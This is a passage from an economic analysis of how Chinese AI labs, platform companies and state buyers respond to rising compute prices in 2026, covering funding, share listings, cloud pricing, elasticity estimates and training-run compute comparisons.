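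With DeepSeek's revenue and margin, the lab could buy 39% as much, an elasticity of -1.4. If it could pass the whole increase on to customers without losing any of them, it could buy 50% as much, and the elasticity would return to -1. A lab with thin margins therefore has to raise prices, slow its service or turn customers away to keep its training run from shrinking faster than the price rises.

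The labs were losing money before they spent anything extra on compute. MiniMax lost $512 million on $53 million of revenue in nine months, according to prospectus figures in Keenable's *China's leading AI labs, 2026* (2026). A loss reported before a listing can include non-cash changes in the value of investors' shares, so MiniMax may have used much less cash than that. Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing*, a Bloomberg report, cites a JPMorgan forecast that AI models and applications will turn profitable around 2028. Until then, investors have to cover any increase in the compute bill.

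### What investors and cloud companies provide

The four labs raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025. Between January and August 2026 they raised 179 billion yuan ($27 billion), including proceeds from share listings. That is about seven times their annualised revenue.

Nearly all of this came from selling shares. In The Business Times' *Chinese stocks turn biggest losers as global AI trade stumbles*, Leonid Mironov, a portfolio manager at Gavekal Capital, calls equity "the default source" of funding for Chinese AI companies. Chinese companies pay more than American ones to issue bonds abroad, and a loss-making lab that rents its servers has little collateral to offer a lender.

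The price of a lab's shares affects its compute budget as much as the price of chips does. A lab worth $50 billion can raise $5 billion by selling 9% of itself. If the price of compute doubles and the lab needs $10 billion, it must sell 17%. If its value has also fallen by 85%, it must sell 57%. Few founders would accept that, so most would probably settle for a smaller training run.

Cloud companies also support the labs. Labs are major customers of the platform companies' data centres, according to Rhodium Group, and Alibaba and Tencent have invested in several labs. A cloud company can pay for its shares in a lab with computing time instead of cash. If the contract specifies compute worth a fixed sum, the lab receives half as much when rents double. If it specifies a fixed number of chip-hours, the cloud company absorbs the increase. These contracts are private, so it is hard to know how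 much compute they cover. The platform companies can also offer less support when they are short of chips and cash, as they were in late 2026.

### From the January listings to the November slump

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was 724 million yuan and MiniMax's was $79 million, according to Caixin's *China’s Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-April Zhipu's shares had risen more than 700% and MiniMax's more than 500%. In May both companies were trading at over 100 times their annualised revenue.

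The boom spread to labs that hadn't gone public. Moonshot completed a round at an $8 billion valuation and immediately started another at $17 billion. By August it was valued at $50 billion. StepFun was expecting to raise nearly $2.5 billion. In April DeepSeek had reportedly been considering a round of at least $300 million at a $10 billion valuation, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Two months later it raised $7.4 billion at five times that valuation.

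Revenue growth explains part of the rise in share prices. Moonshot reportedly earned more in February than in all of 2025, after launching its Kimi K2.5 model, according to Trivium China's *Chinese AI labs see fast growth, still far behind US* (2026). But share prices rose much further than revenue could explain. The STAR 50, an index of companies on Shanghai's technology board, gained about 75% between April and June, when it peaked at over 80 times expected earnings.

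It then lost almost all of that gain. By November it was 43% below its level at the end of July, according to UDN. Zhipu's shares had fallen more than 85% from their June peak but were still worth about three times their issue price. MiniMax's shares had fallen below their issue price. Mint attributes the slide to price cuts by Chinese and American developers, and to the prospect that DeepSeek and Moonshot would list and compete for the same investors. More selling could follow in January, when early investors can start selling 178 million Zhipu shares and 25 million MiniMax shares.

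The state responded by supporting the stock market. State-owned institutions bought shares, and on 2 November the central bank revived a scheme that helps insurers and brokers finance share purchases, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI stock-market struggles are a warning* (2026). Higher share prices would make it easier for labs to raise money without the state having to choose a lab or pay its compute bill.

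### DeepSeek raises more in a falling market

DeepSeek sought 50 billion yuan in its second funding round but suspended the round in July. In October it increased the target to about 100 billion yuan, mainly to pay for computing power, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round*. By late November it had reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan ($16 billion). 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* puts its new valuation at 615.5 billion yuan, and 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026) puts it at 607.8 billion.

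Investors wanted more shares than DeepSeek was offering, and had almost no room to negotiate terms. Many had reasons to invest besides the expected return. Tencent, CATL, China Mobile, China Telecom and several chip companies took part, and state capital made up more than a fifth of the money. DeepSeek's success is therefore poor evidence of whether a weaker lab could raise money from ordinary investors.

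The two rounds brought DeepSeek about $23 billion. Suppose it spent all of that on one frontier run a year, with the first costing $1 billion at American prices and each later run costing 3.5 times as much as the one before. At American prices the money would last a little over three years. At twice the price it would last about two years and seven months, and at four times the price about two years and one month. Each doubling of the price takes only about half a year off, because the cost of frontier runs already doubles in about that time.

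DeepSeek's actual runs have been much smaller. According to HK01, Liang said in May that the company had computing power equal to about 20,000 H100s, and that most of it had arrived in the previous month or two. At the illustrative rent of $2 an hour per H100, using all of it for ninety days would cost $86 million. If the rent doubled, DeepSeek would need another $86 million, less than 0.4% of what it has raised.

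DeepSeek's compute needs will grow quickly. An analyst quoted by the Shanghai Securities News thinks the company is training models with over 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and expects most leading Chinese models to have 5 to 8 trillion next year. If the training data and the parameters used at each step grow in proportion to total parameters, a training run will need 6 to 16 times as much compute. Such a run would cost between $500 million and $1.4 billion at American prices. DeepSeek could afford it even at four times those prices, but not for many years in a row.

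### Where the listings stand

Moonshot has closed what it expects to be its last private round, at a valuation of about $50 billion. It is preparing to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027 and hopes to raise up to $5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026), a Bloomberg report from 23 November.

DeepSeek also aims to list in early 2027, on Shanghai's STAR Market. In September CITIC Securities was examining its business and accounts, but the two had not signed the formal agreement to prepare for a listing, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026). By November DeepSeek planned to start the listing process before the end of the year.

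The Financial Times reported in November that the China Securities Regulatory Commission had informally told investment banks to pause new listings. The pause is a more immediate problem for DeepSeek, which wants to list on the mainland, but DeepSeek has just raised enough money to wait. Moonshot is more exposed to a poor market because it rents the compute it trains on, mostly abroad, and may soon have to replace that compute at a higher price.

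### Labs that left the frontier

A lab can also respond to expensive compute by giving up frontier training. The group of Chinese start-ups still competing has shrunk. In May, Caixin counted five leading ones: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun. The list did not include two earlier contenders, 01.AI and Baichuan. Keenable reports that 01.AI decided in April 2026 to stop training foundation models, though the decision may have come earlier. Keenable also says the company now sells AI for business decisions.

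The cost of compute probably contributed to 01.AI's exit, but other factors may have too. Free models from DeepSeek and others gave 01.AI a cheap alternative to training its own, and price cuts reduced what it could earn from a new model. Baichuan faced the same market, so neither company's exit shows how much the cost of compute mattered.

The export controls could account for only some of that part, because frontier runs were becoming more expensive anyway. Suppose a lab quits when a competitive run costs more than $200 million, and that cost grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. If the controls double the price of compute, the lab quits about six and a half months sooner, and if they quadruple it, about thirteen months sooner.

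When a lab leaves the market, its demand for frontier compute falls to zero, but China's largest training run may not shrink, because the lab's chips, researchers and investors become available to its rivals. Alex Liu, an analyst at Bank of America, expects the more than ten AI labs in China to consolidate, which would leave more compute for each remaining lab.

### Whether money or chips matter more

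Logan Wright of Rhodium thinks finance could matter more than chips in the long run, mainly because of the gap between revenue and capital spending. He considers this gap worse in China than in the United States. The revenue of China's AI labs is less than 8% of the capital spending its largest technology companies expect in 2026. The labs therefore depend on a favourable stock market, which Wright told CNBC has historically been hard to count on in China.

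Investors have kept funding the labs, which counts against his argument. DeepSeek's second round was more than half as large as everything the four labs had raised in the first eight months of the year, and it closed during a slump. Wang says money has been flowing into Chinese AI faster than the industry can absorb it. Cheap methods also reduce how much money the labs need. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had achieved its results with a twentieth of the compute American labs used, though he put China 12 to 18 months behind. He also said that $1 billion of annualised revenue would cover all of DeepSeek's costs, according to the transcript published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, which warns that the transcript may contain errors. DeepSeek already had half that revenue in the summer, but it had not yet planned to spend much more on compute.

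Prices suggest that chips were a tighter limit than money in late 2026. Sellers of B300 servers had raised their asking prices fivefold since the start of the year, even as technology shares collapsed. If a lack of money had been the main problem, sellers would have struggled to ask so much. Liang's statement that DeepSeek was buying as many chips as it could at a reasonable price also fits this, since it implies that the company wanted more chips than it could get, though there was a limit to what it would pay.

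But the chip shortage also increases the need for money. A lab that buys servers instead of renting them has to pay upfront, and in April a B300 server in China cost about as much as three years' rent. If the November rule cuts labs off from overseas data centres, some will have to buy hardware or help finance a data centre in China, as DeepSeek is doing in Inner Mongolia. Zhipu and MiniMax would have to raise that money at a fraction of their June share prices.

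Wright's argument concerns the long run, where it is stronger. If DeepSeek's funding needs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, as the cost of frontier training does, its next yearly round would have to raise about 370 billion yuan, or 60% of the company's value in November. The round after that would have to exceed the company's current value.

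## What observed spending and price changes reveal

DeepSeek raised about $16 billion in late 2026, when sellers of banned servers were asking record prices. Chinese companies as a group were also spending far more on compute than in 2025. Spending depends on how fast demand is growing and how much compute is for sale as well as on price, and in China all three changed together, so the increase doesn't show that companies will pay whatever compute costs.

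### How growth hides the response to price

Suppose the price of compute rises by a factor of P over a year, and the quantity companies would buy at the old price rises by a factor of G. With an elasticity of e, they buy G·P^e times as much as before, and their spending grows by a factor of G·P^(1+e). An analyst can observe spending and perhaps the price, but not G.

UBS analysts put the capital spending of China's internet leaders at about $57 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. Rhodium expects $139 billion from the largest technology companies in 2026. The two estimates may not cover the same companies, but together they suggest that spending grew 2.4-fold. Assuming the average price of compute rose by 50%, the companies bought about 1.6 times as much compute as the year before. The elasticity then depends entirely on the guess for G.

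| Growth in purchases if the price had not risen (G) | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 0 |
| 2 times | -0.5 |
| 2.4 times | -1 |
| 3.7 times | -2 |

None of these guesses is absurd. The highest is close to the factor of 3.5 by which frontier training costs grow each year.

American spending growth seems to be a poor guide to how much Chinese demand would have grown without the price increases, even though the export controls didn't raise prices for American companies. UBS put Chinese spending at roughly a tenth of American spending in 2025, and Moody's forecasts for 2026 put it at about a sixth. These figures imply that Chinese spending grew by a factor about 1.7 times as large as the American one. If Chinese demand would otherwise have grown at the American rate, the elasticity would be about +0.3, which would mean that Chinese companies bought more compute because it had become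 more expensive.

That is implausible. Part of the explanation may be that the forecasters counted different companies, but 2025 was also a poor starting point. Some Chinese companies couldn't get all the chips they wanted that year, so part of the growth in 2026 was catching up.

### When buyers can't get more

When suppliers can't fill every order, changes in purchases measure what suppliers could deliver rather than how buyers respond to price. Suppose a company would buy 100 servers at $500,000 each and 71 at $1 million each, which is an elasticity of -0.5, but its suppliers can deliver only 60. It buys 60 at either price, so an analyst who compares its purchases before and after the price doubles would calculate an elasticity of 0. If deliveries instead fall from 60 to 30 as the price doubles, the analyst would calculate -1, even though the company's willingness to pay is the same.

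Tencent's accounts show how a supply shortage can distort elasticity estimates. Its capital expenditure fell by 24% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, when it couldn't get enough chips. If prices had risen by 20%, an analyst who didn't know about the shortage would calculate an elasticity of -2.5. A year later Tencent spent more than six times as much. If prices had doubled in the meantime, the same method would give +1.6, implying that higher prices increased demand. Spending rose because Tencent, which already had the cash in 2025, had found more chips to buy and rent by late 2026.

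*How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI* (2026), an August article from The Economist carried by Hindustan Times, took a similar view of the whole industry, arguing that Chinese companies had been held back less by a lack of capital than by a lack of things to buy. Even Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years might be out of reach, because US sanctions had cut its chip designers off from TSMC. SMIC, the domestic alternative, can't raise output just by spending more, since the sanctions also limit the equipment it can buy. Mint reports that Yao Shunyu, who leads Tencent's AI work, called chip-manufacturing capacity "the primary bottleneck" in January.

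The article also reports that some video clips from ByteDance took ten hours to process, Moonshot's K3 model had a long waiting list, and certain services from Zhipu and Alibaba's cloud unit sold out within minutes. These queues are weaker evidence than Tencent's unspent cash. A queue shows that customers want more than a company can supply at its price. If the company keeps that price low to win users, it may have a queue even when chips are for sale, because revenue from those users wouldn't pay for the chips.

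A lack of chips was only one reason spending was low. Hindustan Times also points to Chinese businesses' IT budgets, which are less than a tenth of what American firms spend on software, and to investors, who were more likely to punish Chinese technology companies than American ones for spending heavily on AI. So some of the low spending before 2026 probably reflected a judgement that more compute wasn't worth its cost.

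Resale prices offer a partial way around the problem, because buyers who can't get chips at the official price can try resellers. If supply is fixed and the resale price equalizes supply and demand, the elasticity can be worked out from the size of the shortage. In November 2026, compute on a grey-market server cost about four times as much as in America. The elasticity was -0.5 if Chinese companies then had half the compute they would have wanted at American prices, -1 if they had a quarter, and about -0.2 if they had three quarters.

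Nobody knows the share. The grey market is also small, its November prices are mostly asking prices, and its customers are likely to be the buyers most desperate for a server. A large company that hopes for a US licence has good reason to avoid it. The resale price therefore probably exceeds what the average buyer would pay for one more server.

### Choosing between chips in 2024 and 2025

In May 2024, buyers could get as many of Nvidia's H20s, weaker chips designed for China, as they wanted. Early that year, distributors offered servers with eight H20s for 1.4 million yuan, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market*. South China Morning Post's *Nvidia cuts prices on AI chips for China amid heated domestic competition* (2024), a Reuters report, put the price in May at 1.1 million to 1.3 million yuan, 7% to 21% lower. A single H20 cost about 100,000 yuan, while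 Huawei's Ascend 910B cost more than 120,000.

The size of the cut is uncertain. A single chip cost about $13,800 in May, in the middle of the $12,000 to $15,000 range that TechPowerUp's sources had expected, so the discounts may have applied mainly to complete servers or large orders.

Supply-chain sources told Reuters that H20s were plentiful on the market, which DT Next's *Nvidia cuts China prices in Huawei chip fight, sources say* interprets as a sign of weak demand. Public tenders also seemed to show weak demand. Over six months, Reuters found only five state or state-affiliated buyers interested in the H20, compared with more than a dozen for the 910B. But Beijing was telling local firms to buy Chinese chips at the time, as investingLive's *ICYMI* (2024) notes, and state buyers had the most reason to comply.

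Private demand may have been much stronger. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expected Nvidia to ship close to a million H20s to China in the second half of 2024. At 100,000 yuan each, they would have cost about 100 billion yuan, more than Tencent's capital expenditure that year. Estimating an elasticity would require comparable sales data from before and after the price cut, but the H20 had been widely available for only about a month by then.

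The RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, found few buyers in September 2025. It cost about 50,000 yuan ($7,000) and was mainly for inference. In tests it was slower than the RTX 5090, a banned gaming chip available on the grey market for less than half the price, according to CGTN's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor, sources say* (2025), another Reuters report. Some large companies didn't order any. Several were waiting to hear whether they could buy the H20 or the much more powerful B30A, which gave them a reason to hold off even if they thought the 6000D's price was fair.

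In the same week, China's internet regulator told companies to stop testing the chip and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025), which adds that several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. Those plans may still be consistent with the Reuters account of lukewarm demand, because orders for 100,000 chips would have been only 7% of the 1.5 million that JPMorgan had expected Nvidia to make in the second half of the year.

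Both episodes suggest that Chinese buyers compare prices carefully when they can choose between chips, but neither shows how much less compute they would buy if all chips became more expensive. Suppose a company buys two similar chips, and the price of one rises by 20%. If the company switches entirely to the other chip and keeps its total compute the same, its demand for the first chip is extremely elastic, even if its demand for compute hardly responds to price.

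Switching chips is also easier for a company that answers customers' questions than for one that trains models. Mint reported that DeepSeek tried Huawei's and other domestic chips while developing its latest flagship model, found the results unacceptable and used Nvidia's chips for some of the training. The weak orders for the RTX Pro 6000D are therefore a particularly poor guide to how a developer would respond if its largest training run became more expensive.

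### Licensed H200s in 2026

H200 sales reveal little about how Chinese demand responds to price. The United States allowed the sales with a 25% tariff, but every buyer faced the tariff from the start, so there is no earlier period without it to compare. Quantities also depended mostly on the two governments. In January, Chinese officials told some companies to buy H200s only for "necessary" uses such as advanced AI research, according to Mint. American officials had proposed a cap of 75,000 chips per customer, according to *China's AI Cloud Just Got 34% More Expensive* (2026), a blog post. The big internet companies that received about 10,000 chips each had roughly 13% of the proposed limit, while about 600,000 chips sat in Hong Kong.

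Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Chinese demand for the H200 was high, but people at Chinese technology companies told the Wall Street Journal that the chip was no longer good enough for training the most advanced models. Both could be true if companies wanted it for inference and smaller training runs.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in a single quarter despite the tariff, which puts a lower limit on what some buyers would pay. Useful compute on domestic chips cost over 50% more, so these buyers may have chosen the cheaper of two expensive options. The sales don't show how many more chips they would have bought without the tariff.

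### Cloud prices in April 2026

A cloud price list comes closer to the price of compute in general, because if all of a seller's chips become more expensive, a customer can't avoid the increase by choosing another of them. From 18 April 2026, Alibaba charged up to 34% more for computing on its own T-Head chips, according to the same blog post. Baidu raised its AI computing prices by 5% to 30% on the same day, so customers gained little by switching between the two.

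Rising demand helped cause the price increases, so their effect on demand is hard to measure. Use of Alibaba's AI model platform had just grown at a record rate, and the company was moving scarce computing capacity to it. Baidu cited the growth of AI applications and higher hardware costs. If usage kept rising after April, that would mainly reflect a continuation of the growth that had contributed to the price increases.

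Some of Alibaba's cloud services were still selling out within minutes in August, so the higher prices hadn't brought demand down to what the company could supply. Customers may still have cut back in response to them. With an elasticity of -1, a 34% price increase cuts demand by 25%. If demand would otherwise grow by 10% a month, it would recover in about three months, and shortages would return well before August.

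Zhipu was growing faster still, with annualised revenue rising by about 55% a month between January and August. If usage grew at that rate, it would recover from a 25% drop in about three weeks, so monthly totals could hide even a strong response to a price increase of this size. Zhipu also metered some of its services strictly, which limits use without any change in price.

These prices also apply mostly to customers who use AI in their own businesses. A lab that rents compute for training might respond quite differently, especially if it has just raised money and needs the servers for a fixed period.

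### How research spending responds to its cost

Since none of these episodes gives a clean measurement, estimates from related markets are worth considering. The closest long-studied market is probably corporate research, where governments change the price by changing tax rules. In *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?*, Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen (2000) studied nine OECD countries between 1979 and 1997. They calculated the user cost of research, which is the yearly return before tax, including depreciation, that a project must earn to be worth doing:

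user cost = (r + δ)(1 - A)/(1 - τ)

Here r is the real interest rate, δ is the rate at which the research loses value, τ is the corporate tax rate, and A is the value of tax allowances and credits per dollar spent. Suppose r is 5%, δ is 30% and τ is 25%. If the firm can deduct its research spending immediately, A is also 25% and the user cost is 35%. A tax credit of 10% of spending raises A to 35% and lowers the user cost to about 30%, a fall of 13%.

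Bloom and colleagues found an elasticity of about -0.1 in the short run and about -1 in the long run. In the example, the credit would raise research spending by a little over 1% at first and about 15% eventually. If firms close the same fraction of the remaining gap each year, the elasticity is about -0.34 after four years, roughly the time between the first US chip controls and late 2026.

AI developers probably adjust faster than that, because they plan new training runs every few months. But the estimates are still a reason not to treat a small initial response as permanent. A developer may finish a training run at a higher price because it has already hired the staff and prepared the data, then plan a smaller run next time.

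The inputs differ as well. Current spending, such as salaries, had a weight of 90% in the user cost and equipment only 6.4%, whereas chips are among the largest costs of frontier AI. The tax changes were also much smaller than a doubling of the price, and no foreign government limited how much research firms could buy.

Part of the measured response may come from firms moving research abroad, since Bloom and colleagues found some evidence that taxes affected where firms did research. Chinese developers that rented foreign data centres were doing something similar. If the November rule prevents this, they could end up paying higher prices at home that they would previously have avoided by going abroad.

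*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied a programme that cut the corporate tax rate to 15% for firms whose research spending exceeded a set share of sales. After 2008 the threshold was 3% for large firms, 4% for medium ones and 6% for small ones. Among firms close enough to the threshold to respond, the programme raised reported research spending in 2011 by about 25% for large firms, 17% for medium ones and 10% for small ones.

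A firm that crossed the threshold got a lower tax rate on all its profits, so these percentages aren't price elasticities. Suppose a firm has sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 100 million and research spending of 29 million. Spending another million on research would bring it to the 3% threshold and cut its tax by about 10 million, if the ordinary rate is 25%. The million after that would bring no reduction. A developer facing higher chip prices pays more for every chip, so its incentives are very different.

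The study is more useful as a warning about reported spending. Chen, Liu and colleagues estimate that 24.2% of reported research spending was other spending that firms had relabelled. Real research spending still rose by 16.4% at the median firm that joined the programme. Compute subsidies create a similar incentive to report ordinary servers as AI infrastructure, which would overstate how much AI compute the subsidies produced.

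### How token use responds to price

Developers typically charge customers by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Token prices change often, and several companies may sell access to the same open model at different prices. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used this variation to estimate elasticities from daily OpenRouter data.

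The simplest estimate of price elasticity was -0.55. But better models tend to cost more and attract more users, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Comparing companies that sell the same model gave an elasticity of -1.08. Also allowing for lasting differences between the sellers of a model and for daily changes in its popularity gave -1.11.

Comparing different models on OpenRouter made demand look less elastic than it is, giving an elasticity of -0.55 instead of about -1.1. Comparing different labs could bias estimates of Chinese demand for compute in the same way. A lab with a successful model attracts more customers and investors, so it may buy more compute than a weaker lab even when it pays a higher price.

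The higher estimate still doesn't describe the whole market, because when one seller raises its price, its customers can buy the same model from another. They can't do that if every seller charges more, so Demirer and colleagues expect the market's elasticity to be substantially closer to zero. Some of the measured switching is also automatic, because OpenRouter's software can choose the seller for the customer, partly on price.

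*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, also concludes that demand is inelastic overall but varies widely between users. Businesses pay high prices for models that do critical work, while hobbyists and developers running large automated jobs move to cheaper ones. The study reports that making some models very cheap led people to use far more tokens in total. That might mean demand is more elastic for routine tasks, or that people needed time to find uses for cheap models.

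*Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same marketplace, similarly distinguishes short-run price changes from lasting reductions that come with more computing capacity. The daily estimates capture only responses to short-run changes. A business that has built a product around a model won't redesign it the day the price rises, but it might do so over a year.

AI companies sell tokens, and compute is one input to producing them, so the token elasticity corresponds to η in the Hicks-Marshall formula. In the earlier example, an η of 0.5 gave an elasticity of demand for compute of -0.35. Even an η of 1.1 for the whole market would change that only to about -0.65.

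That suggests moderately inelastic demand for the compute that serves customers, at least in the short run and if costs rise for every developer. It is much weaker evidence about demand for compute for frontier training runs, which developers pay for before the new model has any customers.

### A range for each type of buyer

The ranges below are judgements, not statistical estimates, and combine this evidence with the budgets and decision rules in earlier sections. They cover a buyer's response over roughly the year after the full cost per FLOP doubles, assuming the buyer can get as much compute as it wants at the new price.

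| Buyer and what it buys | Judged elasticity | Quantity after the price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Platform company, largest training run | -0.2 to -0.8 | 87% to 57% |
| Platform company, all compute | -0.5 to -1.2 | 71% to 44% |
| DeepSeek, largest training run | -0.3 to -1 | 81% to 50% |
| Other independent labs, largest training run | -1 to -2 | 50% to 25% |
| State computing centres and telecoms operators, all compute | -0.2 to -1 | 87% to 50% |

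The elasticity range for a platform company's largest training run starts close to zero because the company can move chips from other work to protect the run, and doubling the cost of a $1 billion run would take only a small part of Tencent's quarterly cash. The range extends to -0.8 because a company that could pay the higher price might still choose a slightly smaller run if the model would be nearly as good. The range for all compute is more negative because Tencent couldn't have covered a doubling in cost with cash from its operations, and Alibaba is already trying to return to positive free cash flow.

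DeepSeek has enough money to pay double for several training runs, but it has no other large business to fund later ones. The other independent labs are more exposed to price increases. A lab on a fixed budget starts with an elasticity of -1, and thin margins can push that below -2 unless the lab raises its own prices or limits use, so -2 seems a sensible lower end.

The elasticity range for the state is wide because there is little evidence on how its computing centres respond to price. Some owners kept half-empty centres running, which suggests they weren't very concerned about poor returns. But a city government with a fixed budget for servers will buy half as many when the price doubles, even if it considers them strategic.

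The rows for platform companies and DeepSeek matter most for China's largest training run. Their ranges cover the first doubling in price and may not hold at much higher prices, because a company that accepts one doubling may refuse the next if it runs out of money or domestic chips become cheaper. The price elasticity of demand for any single brand of chip is probably well below -1 if buyers can get a usable alternative.

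### Data that would narrow the ranges

Alibaba's April price increase could produce a much better estimate. Customers with existing contracts kept their old prices until the end of their billing cycles, according to the blog post on the increase. Companies with similar needs therefore started paying more at different times, for reasons that may have had little to do with their demand.

Suppose usage rose by 20% between April and July among customers who paid 34% more, and by 35% among similar customers still on their old prices. The difference would imply an elasticity of about -0.4. Market growth would affect both groups and largely cancel out. For this comparison, Alibaba would need to release usage data by customer and renewal date, and exclude customers whose use it had capped.

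Huawei's order books could help show how purchases respond to price. Its quotes for the Ascend 950DT rose by 20% to 50% in two months, so the quantities customers requested before and after would be informative even if Huawei couldn't deliver them all. These requests may overstate demand, because a company that expects to receive half of what it orders may order twice what it wants. Cancellations after a price increase, or the deposits customers paid, would be more reliable.

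The most useful record for training runs would show how each company divides its chip-hours between its largest run, smaller experiments and serving customers. If the largest run's share stayed the same as prices rose, its compute would shrink in proportion to the company's total. If its share rose, the company was protecting that run, and the fall in total purchases would overstate the effect of higher prices on the company's best model.

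## What has happened to the training runs

Developers rarely publish how much compute their largest training runs used. Outsiders usually estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters a model uses for each token by the number of tokens in its training data, then by six, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Its figure for OpenAI's rival model, o1, is ten times higher, but this is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added little compute. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so its total is equivalent to training on about 18 trillion tokens. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, uses 65 billion parameters per token, according to *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.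 K3 would have needed 7 × 10^24 FLOP if it was trained on as many tokens as R1, or 2 × 10^25 if it was trained on three times as many.

The best evidence for Zhipu and MiniMax is their spending on research compute, which both disclosed when they listed in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of it went to the final runs that produced released models. They assume that a chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and does useful work at 15% to 35% of its peak speed during pretraining, the stage that builds a model's basic abilities. At the midpoints of those ranges, a dollar buys about 4 × 10^17 FLOP, and each company's final runs over a year total roughly 10^25 FLOP.

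| Training runs | Date | Estimated FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | Guess from the assumed base model |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Grok-3 (xAI, an American developer) | February 2025 | Over 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| All Zhipu's released models | October 2024 to September 2025 | About 10^25 in total | Converted from spending, and could be half or double |
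| All MiniMax's released models | 2025 | About 10^25 in total | As for Zhipu; includes video models |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 0.7–2 × 10^25 | Assumes 18 to 54 trillion tokens |
| American frontier | July 2026 | About 10^27 | Extrapolates from Grok-3 at fivefold growth a year |

Epoch AI counts Grok-3 as the first model above 10^26 FLOP. On these figures, R1 used a tenth as much compute as o1, and K3 used between 1/140 and 1/50 of what the trend implies for the American frontier. The trend figure is the weakest in the table, but the LessWrong discussion also points to a large gap. It estimates that K3's design makes its 65 billion parameters as useful as 160 billion, a sixth of its estimate for a larger American model. If both developers increased their training data in proportion to parameters, a sixfold gap in parameters means a 36-fold gap in compute.

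In April 2026, Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute had grown, but not dramatically. It also warns that the largest run doesn't always produce the best model. Grok-3 and Grok-4 were probably inefficient for their size, and it guesses that the same is true of ByteDance's Doubao Pro.

### Protecting the final run by cutting experiments

Published training costs usually cover only the final run. DeepSeek said it had trained its model for $6 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP would cost between $5 million and $22 million, so the claim is plausible for a single run. But developers spend far more on experiments, on generating training data and on models they never release. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Zhipu and 22.6% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's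 share was in that range, it spent $27 million to $63 million on research compute in total.

Because final training runs use a small part of a lab's research compute, the lab can keep them at full size by cutting the rest. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, including about $32 million on final runs. If the price of compute had doubled and MiniMax's budget had stayed the same, it could have kept its final runs at full size by cutting its other research compute to 35% of the plan. Its total compute would have halved, an elasticity of -1, while the elasticity for the final runs would have been 0. The cuts would have set back its next model, because a lab needs experiments to find better methods.

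A lab that follows others can skip some experiments by learning what already works, so Denain and Wu expected Chinese labs to devote a larger share of their compute to final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Zhipu doesn't. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded.

### How much compute each country has

American companies had computing power equal to about 20 million H100s by June 2026, according to the Epoch AI figures in UDN's article. That is nearly eight times the 2.6 million that Chinese companies owned.

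Estimates of China's compute depend on whether they include smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* excludes them and gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled in by then, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all China's compute.

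ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's compute at about 2.7 million H100s, including capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. A ChinaTalk colleague estimated 2.8 million by adding up the work the chips have to do, though he admits to a lot of guessing.

IFP's estimate is higher because it is for a later date. In October 2026, a few weeks before the November rule, IFP expected China to have access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s by the end of the year, according to Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026). About 1.7 million would come from domestic chips, 0.85 million from legal imports, 1 million from smuggling and 1 million from rentals abroad. IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with rentals providing over 40% of the growth.

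China's stock of chips would be large enough for a frontier run if it were concentrated in one lab, as CSIS imagined. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 37,000 H100s for ninety days at 35% utilisation, or 1.4% of the stock of 2.6 million, and a run of 10^27 would need 14%. But the chips are spread among many companies, and DeepSeek had the equivalent of only about 20,000 H100s in May. Large sites are also scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

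Domestic production won't fill the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

### Sixteen times the compute and a lead of months

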